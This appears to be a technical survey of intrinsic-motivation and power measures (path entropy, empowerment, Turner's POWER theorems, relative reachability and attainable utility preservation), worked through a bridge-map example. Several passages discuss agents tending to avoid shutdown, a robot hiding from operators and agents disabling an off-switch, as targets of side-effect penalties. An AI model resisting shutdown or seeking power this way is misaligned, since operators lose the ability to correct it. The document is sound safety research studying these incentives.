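A state that the agent can never leave, with "stay" as its only action, is worth zero. No state can be worth less when the weights are not negative, so the agent avoids death without having survival as a goal. It seeks food for the same reason. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put agents in an arena of four connected rooms, each five squares by five with food in one corner. Every step used one unit of energy, the agent could store up to 100, and at zero it could never move again. The occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and headed for food with almost no variation when it was running low. A second agent, which was rewarded for staying alive and made enough random moves to match the occupancy agent's survival, spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which only moved at random, starved before it had seen much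 of the arena.

The occupancy agent values food for the movement it makes possible, so it has a reason to eat food as well as to keep it within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer had hinted at a similar idea by suggesting that causal entropy might provide a physical definition of wealth.

An empowerment agent with a five-step horizon in the same arena moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. When the agents controlled a cart with a pole, the empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, while the occupancy agent swung it through a wide range of angles. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain that an empowerment agent moves to the accessible state with the highest score and tends to stay there. An occupancy agent has to keep varying its actions to collect entropy.

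*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that cannot see everything that matters. The agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and the agent could check a source only by visiting it. It could hold 30 units of energy and gained 15 from a meal. It wandered widely and switched between the sources when it had more than about 15 units, and headed for food when it had less.

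Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the occupancy agent with an active inference agent, which tries to reach preferred states and to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states. Here its only preference was to avoid running out of energy. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The empowerment agent also settled near one source, but it was at a disadvantage because its horizon was five steps and the sources were eight steps apart, so from one source it could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered that a ten-step horizon would take too much computation.

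The occupancy agent has no goals, yet it makes trips to find food. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, attributes this apparent purpose to the long-term objective, which counterbalances the tendency to maximise entropy greedily at every step. An agent that maximised entropy only over its next move would have no reason to walk straight to a meal.

### Noise that counts as choice

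Path entropy measures the variety of an agent's possible paths, whether that variety comes from the agent's choices or from its environment. Suppose a strong wind blows on the far side of the bridge. Whatever the agent does in cell 2 or in a far room, the wind carries it to one of the 8 far rooms at random. The path entropy after crossing is 6 bits at n = 3, the same as without the wind, although the agent now has no control. In version B, an agent guided by path entropy would still cross, while an agent guided by empowerment would stay, because its empowerment is 1.58 bits in camp and 0 in the wind.

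The maximum occupancy principle can partly separate choices from noise, depending on β and on which actions the designer lists. This table shows how many bits each step on the far side adds when α = 1.

| Far side | Path entropy | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 working exits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wind, 1 available action | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Wind, 8 available actions that change nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

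At β = 0, the wind adds nothing to the score, but eight disconnected buttons score as much as eight working doors. At β = 1, the buttons and the wind both count, and the room where nothing works gets the highest score. A negative β subtracts the noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention using a negative β to approximate empowerment but do not pursue it.

They tested a version of the windy room in one of the four rooms of their arena, where every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a positive β spent more time there as β rose. Agents with a higher γ, which look further ahead, spent less time there, but only because they could not reliably get to food from inside the room. On the bridge map the agent doesn't need to eat, and a longer horizon would make the windy side more attractive.

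The same term affects the agent's behavior in another of their experiments, where the agent shared its arena with a pet that moved at random. The agent could open or close a fence that confined the pet. At β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, since working the lever was just another action. At β = 1 the agent left it open almost always. This gives the pet more room, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call it a basic form of altruism. But the agent gains only because it can't predict where the pet will go, so it would have gained just as much from releasing a balloon that drifted in the same random way.

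*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes a stricter remedy for noise, a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. The agent chooses a single action, and the score reflects how much that action can alter the path that follows. The score excludes variation that the agent doesn't control, so the windy rooms score 0. On the bridge map, however, cell 1 also scores 0 at every horizon, because it offers only one action and the score gives no credit for choices that come after a corridor. An agent using this score would therefore stay in camp even with no wind and 8 working exits ahead.

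### Grapes, marriage and what counts as an option

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the causal entropic force in the New Yorker soon after it appeared. In *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013), they called the force's physics "make-believe", since no real cart balances a pole unaided. They also argued that sensible agents often narrow their futures. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting indefinitely to keep both options open. People who marry deliberately restrict their options, and this doesn't make marriage irrational. They wrote that the theory could survive such cases only by "making different stories about what counts as an option" for each situation.

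The objection that an agent would wait for ever applies more to long-horizon empowerment than to path entropy. In version A, the empowerment agent waits for ever, while an agent maximising path entropy gives up the camp for the richer side. A defender of path entropy could similarly argue that marriage closes off other partners but opens a life with its own branching choices. But the agent would then marry because married life branches more, whereas someone who marries for love may be content with a life that branches less. The ape's preference for the grape is harder still to explain. If both foods supply the same energy, they allow the same movement afterwards, so neither causal entropy nor the occupancy principle gives the ape a reason to prefer one.

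The complaint about different stories is also partly justified. In the windy rooms, the result depended on the value of β and on whether the designer listed eight useless buttons as actions. Marcus and Davis point out that in the tool puzzle, Wissner-Gross arranged for the ape disc to have the most options when it could touch the food disc. The simulation shows that the force can move the disc to a state with more options, but getting food is such a state because of the set-up.

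Ball at first protested against the criticism, then partly accepted it. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) defends the physics as a "what if" exercise. Physicists often develop intuitions by asking how a system would behave under a rule that nature may not follow. Ball thought the paper made modest claims about real intelligence, but that a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, went much too far. The video showed animals using tools alongside the discs and included a claim that the software could make money trading stocks. Davis replied that they disagreed partly because of their disciplines, since a physicist may be taken with one short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about parsimony.

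## Average value over many goals: what the power-seeking theorems reward

POWER accounts for what an agent might want, unlike empowerment and path entropy. Turner and colleagues define it as how well an agent could do from a given state if it pursued a goal perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. An ape that doesn't yet know whether it likes grapes or cucumbers has more POWER with both in reach than with only one.

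### The formula

The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s for that reward function, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward at s, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The remaining rewards start one step later, so an agent that received 1 at every later step would get a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ). The factor (1 − γ)/γ scales that total back to 1, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

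The simplest set of goals gives each state its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of k such draws averages k/(k + 1). An agent in a cell with no exit can collect only that cell's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can move between two rooms and stay in either can settle in the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. If it has to leave the second room after one step, its POWER is 7/12 at γ = 1, because it can collect that room's reward at most every other step.

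*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, compares this to judging a position from behind a veil of ignorance, before learning one's goal. In one example, an agent can eat candy or wait, then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend if it waited. The candy, the chocolate and the hug are each permanent once chosen. When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, so the agent takes the better of candy and waiting and has a POWER of 2/3. When γ is close to 1, only the final state counts, and the agent can reach all three, so its POWER is 3/4.

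The share of goals is the fraction of reward functions for which an action is optimal. In the same example, waiting is optimal for half of the reward functions when γ is close to 0. When γ is close to 1, it is optimal for two thirds, because two of the three final states come after the wait. Turner uses this share to formalize instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals converge on an action if it is optimal for most of those goals.

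### What "most reward functions" means

Both numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only candy, eating it at once would be optimal for every one of them. Even an inescapable dead end has the highest possible POWER if every reward function in the average rewards only that dead end.

To avoid relying on one set of goals, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in every possible order. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, given any reward function, the statement is true for at least as many of its permutations as it is false for. They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions, which they need to compare POWER.

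Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: the player dies, gets a cherry or gets an apple. The player can get either fruit by avoiding a nearby ghost. A reward function assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to these endings in some order. Death gets the 10 points in two of the six possible orders and a fruit gets them in the other four, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for four of the six. The result is the same if we start with a reward function that favours death, because permuting it gives the same six orders.

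This use of "most" is weaker than it sounds, because a tie is enough. It also counts every permutation equally, however unlikely anyone is to have that goal. Turner and colleagues note that designers of AI systems try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing permutations at random, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

### The theorems and their conditions

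A reversible move hardly changes a far-sighted agent's POWER. Proposition 5.5 covers two states where the agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0 at γ = 1.

Proposition 6.9 compares a wider action with a narrower one. The wider action must allow a copy of everything the narrower one allows. In other words, after swapping the names of some states in pairs, every schedule of visits that can follow the narrower action can also follow the wider one, including the timing. The proposition has two conclusions, which hold at every γ from 0 to 1:

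- The wider action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions, provided that the agent can't return to its present state after the narrower action.
- The wider action is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them (or an equivalent action) now.

Turner and colleagues apply this to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal robots tend not to break it straight away.

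Theorem 6.13 covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward (γ = 1). It compares two sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in one room forever or circling through several. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither set may share any states with the remaining patterns that could be best for some goal. When these conditions hold, for most reward functions, the best pattern lies in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one. The theorem applies in many more environments than Proposition 6.9 because it ignores routes and delays. However, it predicts only where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues warn that it doesn't determine which actions agents take to get there.

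These results assume irreversibility rather than prove it. It is an explicit condition for the comparison of POWER in Proposition 6.9. Theorem 6.13 has consequences for the agent's next action when its available actions lead to separate regions, so that entering one means giving up the other. If an agent can always turn back, a wrong turn only delays it, and at γ = 1 delay does not reduce the value it can achieve.

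The best-known application, shutdown, depends on this premise. A corollary of the theorem implies that agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any particular resting state. This doesn't stop a robot from idling in the middle of a room, because it can leave later. But Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

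In tic-tac-toe every move is irreversible, so the theory can only compare how much each one leaves open. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a position in which every move but one ends the game at once. The remaining move keeps five other final positions available. With random rewards for final positions and γ close to 1, that move is optimal for 50% of goals, and each game-ending move is optimal for 10%.

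*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticises power-seeking theorems for making substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces, and argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power will rank the agent's options. Proposition 6.9 has this limitation on the bridge map, where it doesn't apply to either version. The corridor makes an agent that crosses wait before it can choose a room, so neither action allows a copy of the other's schedules. Without the corridor, the proposition would imply that crossing has the higher POWER in version B at every γ.

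### Why no move can add POWER at γ = 1

At γ = 1, POWER is the best long-run average reward the agent can attain, averaged over its possible goals. In a deterministic world, the argument about long-horizon empowerment carries over. An agent that moves from s to s′ could already have done from s anything it can do from s′, and the extra step makes no difference to a long-run average. For every reward function, then, the best average from s is at least as high as the best from s′, and so

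POWER(s, 1) ≥ POWER(s′, 1).

When a move's result is certain, it can't raise the agent's POWER. A reversible move leaves POWER unchanged, and an irreversible one may lower it. The woman who becomes a surgeon gains no POWER by doing so, because her POWER at twenty already included every future she could have as a surgeon. When chance affects the result, a lucky outcome can raise POWER, but the expected POWER after an action still can't exceed what the agent had before.

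Below γ = 1 a move can raise POWER, but only slightly. The bound follows from a lemma that Turner and colleagues prove in their appendix. An agent at s can always choose to go to s′, where it receives the reward R(s′) and then everything that s′ makes possible, one step later than if it had started there. For some goals it has a better choice, so

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ) E[R(s′)] + γ POWER(s′, γ).

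Rearranging this gives the most that one move can add:

POWER(s′, γ) − POWER(s, γ) ≤ (1 − γ)(POWER(s′, γ) − E[R(s′)]).

With uniform rewards, E[R(s′)] is 1/2 and POWER is below 1, so one move adds less than (1 − γ)/2 to POWER, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. On the bridge map, an agent with γ = 0.9 has a POWER of 0.850 in corridor cell 1 and 0.889 in cell 2. This gain of 0.039 is the most that a move into cell 2 can add, because cell 1 offers no other move. The move brings the agent one step closer to the 8 far rooms but doesn't add any new rooms.

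Small gains in POWER can add up over many moves. Applying the bound k times shows that k moves add at most (1 − γᵏ)(POWER at the end − 1/2). At γ = 0.99, a hundred moves could add almost 0.32. In an informal account, Turner gives the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible to a random point on Earth. Driving to the nearest airport is usually a good start, though not for someone with a private jet that can fly from anywhere. Most destinations are closer from the airport than from home, but the traveller could have reached them from home too.

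Turner and colleagues use "seeking POWER" to compare actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the agent's expected POWER after it is at least as high. Neither action has to increase POWER. For a far-sighted agent in a deterministic world, seeking POWER essentially means choosing the action that loses less of it.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. Turner declines to say whether the clown gained power overall. The clown sought POWER by stealing the money and threw POWER away by burning it. Turner also points out that consumers earn money to spend it, not to save it for ever. Most agents will likewise use up their POWER at some point, because they can't get what they want otherwise.

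### Scoring the bridge example

At γ = 1, only rooms where the agent can stay forever affect POWER, so the corridor doesn't count. With independent uniform rewards, an agent in version A that has stayed can settle in the best of 11 rooms and has a POWER of 11/12. In version B, an agent that has stayed can choose from only 3 rooms and has a POWER of 3/4. An agent that has crossed can choose from 8 rooms and has a POWER of 8/9.

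| | POWER after "stay" | POWER after "cross" | Share of goals for which crossing at once is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, γ = 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 56% |
| Version B, γ = 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 56% |
| Version A, γ = 1 | 11/12 = 0.917 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 8/11 = 73% |
| Version B, γ = 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 8/11 = 73% |

(In the last two rows, the share of goals is the limit as γ approaches 1. At exactly γ = 1, an agent in version A that wants a far room loses nothing by crossing later, so staying for now is optimal too.)

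In version B the agent has a POWER of 11/12 before it chooses, since every room is still available. Crossing lowers this by 1/36 and staying lowers it by 1/6, so crossing is the POWER-seeking move even though it leaves the agent with less POWER than it had before.

The discount factor matters in version B because the corridor delays the benefit of crossing. Staying gives a POWER of 3/4 at any γ, while crossing gives (1 − γ)/2 + 8γ/9, which is higher when γ is above 9/14 (about 0.64). In version A, staying gives more POWER at every γ. Like the far-sighted empowerment agent, an agent that always moved to the state with the most POWER would therefore never cross in version A.

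When γ is close to 1, crossing is best for 8 in 11 goals, those whose best room is on the far side. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by waiting in camp, so it crosses at once. An agent whose best room is in camp never crosses. Neither agent benefits from a bridge that stays open, so the share is the same in both versions. At γ = 0.9, some agents stay in camp because a slightly better room doesn't make up for the delay of walking the corridor. Below about 0.85, staying is best for most goals.

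Turner and colleagues conclude in the original paper's abstract that most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available and, for agents maximising average reward, to head for larger sets of final states. These two conclusions conflict in version A, where an agent has to stay to keep its options but has to cross to reach the larger set. In version B, an agent does both by crossing. Theorem 6.13 applies to version A and implies that the agent ends up on the far side for most goals.

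### Mean and majority

Proposition B.1 in the same paper shows that one action can lead to more POWER than another and still be optimal for fewer goals. The proof uses a small map where one road leads to a junction with three destinations and a second road goes more directly to two of them. At γ = 1 and with uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at the junction and 2/3 on the direct road. Yet going to the junction is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, because it is a detour unless the best destination is the one the direct road misses.

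POWER is a mean, so it depends on how much reward is lost under each goal, whereas the share of goals depends only on how many favour an action. In version A, crossing loses nothing in the long run if the agent's best room is on the far side. If its best room is in camp, the agent must settle for the best of the other 8, and its reward at every later step is lower by 11/108 on average, or about 0.10. This happens for 3 goals in 11, and 3/11 × 11/108 = 1/36, which is the whole difference between 11/12 and 8/9. Staying one more step delays the agent under the other 8 goals in 11, but a single delay has no effect on a long-run average. POWER therefore favours staying, because the loss from crossing under a minority of goals is larger than the loss from waiting under the majority.

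POWER is a sensible guide for someone who will find out tomorrow what they want, and who would regret having crossed if it turned out to be the camp. The share of goals describes agents that already know what they want. An agent that used POWER itself as its goal would always act as if it were going to find out tomorrow. In one of Turner's informal examples, an agent has six final states available and keeps the most POWER by staying where it is. Turner thinks an optimal agent that cares about the future is unlikely to stay, since at least one of the six is probably worth having.

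Depending on how rewards are distributed, the option with the higher average value can also differ from the one that is optimal for most reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* includes a map on which the agent can go up to a dead end or right to a place where it still has a choice. Rewards follow a skewed distribution in which high values are more common than low ones. At one discount factor, going up is optimal for about 91% of reward functions. An agent at the dead end collects a single reward forever, while an agent that goes right collects a mixture of several. A single draw from this distribution is usually above average, so it usually beats the mixture. Occasional low draws bring down the mean but make going right optimal for only a small share of reward functions.

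### POWER on a grid

Grid worlds show how POWER depends on location and on the discount factor. On a three-by-three grid, an agent can stay on its square or move one square up, down, left or right. As γ approaches 0, only the squares within one step matter. Counting its own square, the agent has 3 of these in a corner, 4 at the middle of a side and 5 in the centre, so its POWER approaches 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively.

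In a maze, a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least in dead ends. Junctions of the same kind score about the same wherever they are. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), position in the maze as a whole matters more, and a few central squares score highest. For example, one junction is at least 10 steps from the bottom right of the maze, while another is no more than 7 steps from any square. The short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more at the central one. On an irregular grid of 220 squares, POWER has many local peaks at γ = 0.1 and a few central ones at γ = 0.99.

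Heat maps of these results can exaggerate the far-sighted agent's advantage, because each map's colours run from its own lowest score to its highest. Every move in these grids is reversible. By Proposition 5.5, neighbouring squares can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and all squares have equal POWER at γ = 1. On the three-by-three grid, each would score 9/10. The agent can reach every square from any other, so the differences at lower γ come only from how quickly it can get there. Because the grids contain no irreversible moves, they give no evidence about how POWER weighs a permanent loss against a gain.

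### Agents that don't choose optimally

POWER assumes that the agent will find the best policy for whatever goal it has. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give strange results. Under some policy, a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best that exists.

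In one example, an agent has an enormous number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth and all the rest to a fifth. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right because three final states are available there and only two on the left. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost never discover the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach two final states on the left and one on the right. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, its score at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 once it can reach them all.

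This second version can rise at γ = 1, because the agent can learn to do things it previously couldn't do on purpose. It fits the surgeon better than ordinary POWER does, because at twenty she could have picked up a scalpel but would not have known what to do with it. Turner and colleagues' theorems assume optimal policies, so they don't cover this version.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the paper "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the paper gives an unrealistic picture of reward in reinforcement learning. Rewards adjust an AI system during training, but the trained system doesn't necessarily try to maximise them. Turner refers readers to his later work with Tadepalli as more realistic.

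Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a condition they call retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting as input, such as a reward function used in training. Suppose that every setting that makes the agent choose from a small set of outcomes can be permuted into n different settings that make it choose from a larger set. If no two of the original settings share any of these permuted settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many lead to the larger set. On the bridge map in version B, n = 2 for an agent that picks its favourite room, because the 8 far rooms contain two separate copies of the 3 camp rooms.

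An agent can satisfy the condition without choosing well, for example by picking a final state at random, but a procedure that picks the same outcome whatever its setting may not satisfy it. The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, explores too little for any of the reward functions considered to make it leave the first room. A better explorer might visit three more rooms and find a sword. If its rewards made it stay for the key in the first room, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to produce stronger tendencies of this kind. They don't yet see how to apply the result to some more realistic models, such as worlds with infinitely many states that the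 agent can only partly observe.

Counting permutations doesn't show how often agents will have each goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. A reward function can include scruples like these by giving low rewards to states in which someone has robbed a bank. Turner's count gives each such function the same weight as each of its permutations, most of which assign those low rewards to other states. An agent built to look after the camp will stay there, even though 8 goals in 11 favour crossing.

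## Reachability penalties: measures designed to favour reversible moves

Empowerment, path entropy and POWER all score a position by what lies ahead of it. A reachability penalty compares the position an action leads to with the position the agent would otherwise be in, and subtracts points for the difference. Researchers designed such penalties to keep AI agents from causing side effects, which are changes to the world that the agent's task doesn't require. In the standard example, a robot crossing a room breaks a vase on the shortest path because nobody thought to give the vase a value. Designers can't list every such object, but breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so a general penalty for lost states covers vases and anything else that is hard to restore.

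### Charging for lost states

The simplest reachability penalty applies when an agent can no longer return to one particular state, usually its starting state. The penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. A post from the Future of Life Institute adds that an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette cannot return to its starting state anyway, so the penalty does nothing to deter further irreversible acts.

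Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the single state with all states. Their measure starts from R(s, x), the reachability of state x from state s. If the agent needs at least N steps to get from s to x, R(s, x) is γ^N, and if it can never get there, R(s, x) is 0. (When chance plays a part, R is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves.) Relative reachability is then

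d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline state, which represents what would have happened otherwise, and the sum runs over all |S| states. Each state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty. Taking the maximum with 0 ignores states that have become easier to reach, so gains aren't penalised and don't offset losses. At each step the agent receives r − βd, where r is the reward for its task and β sets the weight of the penalty.

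Krakovna and colleagues tested reachability penalties on a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither path lets the agent restore the starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. On a scale where the longer, safe path scores 1 and the corner path scores 0, an agent penalised only for losing access to that single starting state scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty. An agent with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right.

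### Charging for any change

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total the agent could collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

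Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by Scale expresses the change as a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. λ has the same role as β. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalises getting better at an auxiliary goal as much as getting worse at it.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining abilities, as well as for losing them, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. A robot that is off cannot pursue any goal, so hiding improves its prospects for nearly every auxiliary goal. If the measure penalises only losses, the robot can hide without penalty, and its operators can no longer correct it.

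Turner and colleagues tested this on five small grids, each with a different possible side effect: jamming a crate in a corner (Options), running into a person (Damage), disabling the agent's off-switch (Correction), rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back (Offset), and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). The agent earned 1 point for its task. The evaluation subtracted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction.

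| Agent | Baseline | Do gains cost? | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | doing nothing this step | yes | none |
| AUP, losses only | doing nothing this step | no | Correction |
| AUP | doing nothing since the start | yes | Offset |
| AUP | starting state | yes | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | doing nothing since the start | no | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | none | no | Options, Damage, Correction |

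The first two agents differ only in whether they are penalised for gains, and only the penalised one left its off-switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in their off-switch test when the baseline was doing nothing from the start. The agent also has to look far enough ahead. A version of AUP that compared acting with waiting for just one step disabled the switch, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it on the next.

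The auxiliary goals were random reward functions that carried no information about crates or people. The default was 30, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting its ability to pursue a few random goals often protects its ability to pursue the one the designer cares about.

### Choosing the baseline

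The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. When the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as a loss, so agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. They scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

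If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the sushi disappears anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it. But this baseline led to bad behaviour on a grid where the agent earned points for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise break it. With discounting, saving the vase made the states with a broken vase harder to reach, which incurred a penalty at every step. The agent therefore collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this problem because the agent could still break the vase at any time.

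Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline compares the state after the agent's current action with the state if it had done nothing for that step. The penalty applies to each effect only once, so the agent has no reason to reverse its own good work. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase still falling from a tall building, the agent simulates doing nothing from both states and compares the results.

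Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case that this baseline gets wrong. An agent on its way to a shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommend a baseline that runs from the start of the task, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

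It is hard to make an agent close the door without also making it put the rescued vase back on the belt. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan gave Turner a grimmer version of the second case, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have. Turner did not yet know of a clean way to separate the two cases.

### Scoring the bridge example

A simplified, undiscounted version of both penalties is enough for the bridge map. It is based on which of the 13 cells the agent can still reach, with "stay" as the baseline. For AUP, the agent has one auxiliary goal per cell, worth 1 if it can reach that cell and 0 if it can't, and the total is divided by 13 instead of by Scale. Because only cells count, burning fuel is penalised only for the access the agent loses.

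| | Cells lost by crossing | Cells gained by crossing | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 | 0 | 3/13 | 3/13 |
| Version B | 3 | 10 | 3/13 | 13/13 |

Crossing gains reachable cells only in version B, where staying would make every cell beyond the camp unreachable. Relative reachability ignores those 10 gained cells. AUP penalises them as well as the lost cells, so its penalty reaches the maximum.

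Far-sighted empowerment and POWER favour staying in version A and crossing in version B. AUP, however, penalises crossing more in version B than in version A, and its published scaling widens the gap. Dividing the penalty by Scale gives 3/13 in version A and 13/3 in version B. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the final penalties are about 0.15 and 2.9. If a task on the far side were worth 1 point and delay didn't matter, the agent would cross in version A, where it could have waited, but refuse to cross in version B, where it had only one chance.

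Under both measures, the penalty for staying in version B is zero, even though staying permanently closes off ten cells, because an agent that does nothing loses them too. If the baseline were the starting state, with the bridge still open, the penalty with either measure would be 10/13 for staying and only 3/13 for crossing. The agent would then have a reason to cross just to stop the closing bridge from removing options, much as the other agents had a reason to save the sushi.

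In a deterministic world, no move adds to what the agent could already reach, so an undiscounted penalty registers a gain over the baseline only if the agent would lose options by doing nothing, as when a bridge is closing or a shutdown is coming. With discounting, getting closer to a cell also counts as a gain. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for crossing in version A is 0.22 under relative reachability and 0.28 under AUP with the same 13 goals, because crossing brings the far rooms one step nearer.

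A preference for reversible moves and a preference against gaining leverage are therefore separate design choices. Suppose the bridge could carry the agent both ways but would close for good unless the agent propped it open. By propping it open, the agent would keep access to 10 cells it would otherwise lose, and would lose access to none. The relative reachability penalty for this would be 0, and the AUP penalty would be 10/13. A designer who worries about what the agent might do with its new reach has a reason to penalise this gain even when every step is reversible, but one who only wants the agent to be able to go back does not.

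A penalty on lost empowerment would be a poor substitute for either measure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when an agent loses one state and gains another. In version B, long-horizon empowerment is higher after crossing than after staying, so the penalty would be zero even though the agent loses the whole camp.

All these measures count what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on AI systems that care for others, makes this point about AUP and the future-task method. If crossing the bridge stranded another person in the camp, the penalty would be no higher unless the stranding also changed what the agent could reach or achieve.

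### Useful acts that cannot be undone

Krakovna and colleagues argue that penalising lost states need not rule out worthwhile irreversible actions, such as making an omelette, because a penalty is more flexible than a ban. A rule that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable penalty weight β, an agent would not break a vase to save a few steps but would still break eggs to make an omelette.

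Their 2020 paper tested this with puzzles in which the agent had to collect coins that then disappeared, so it couldn't finish without doing something irreversible. The agent could save time by pushing boxes out of its way to places where it couldn't get them back. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for keeping its starting state reachable caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no such reward. An agent rewarded for being able to complete possible future tasks caused none. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest weight that still let the agent finish its task. A neural-network approximation was less reliable, averaging 0.53 side effects. In deterministic worlds, the future-task reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability when it uses the same baseline.

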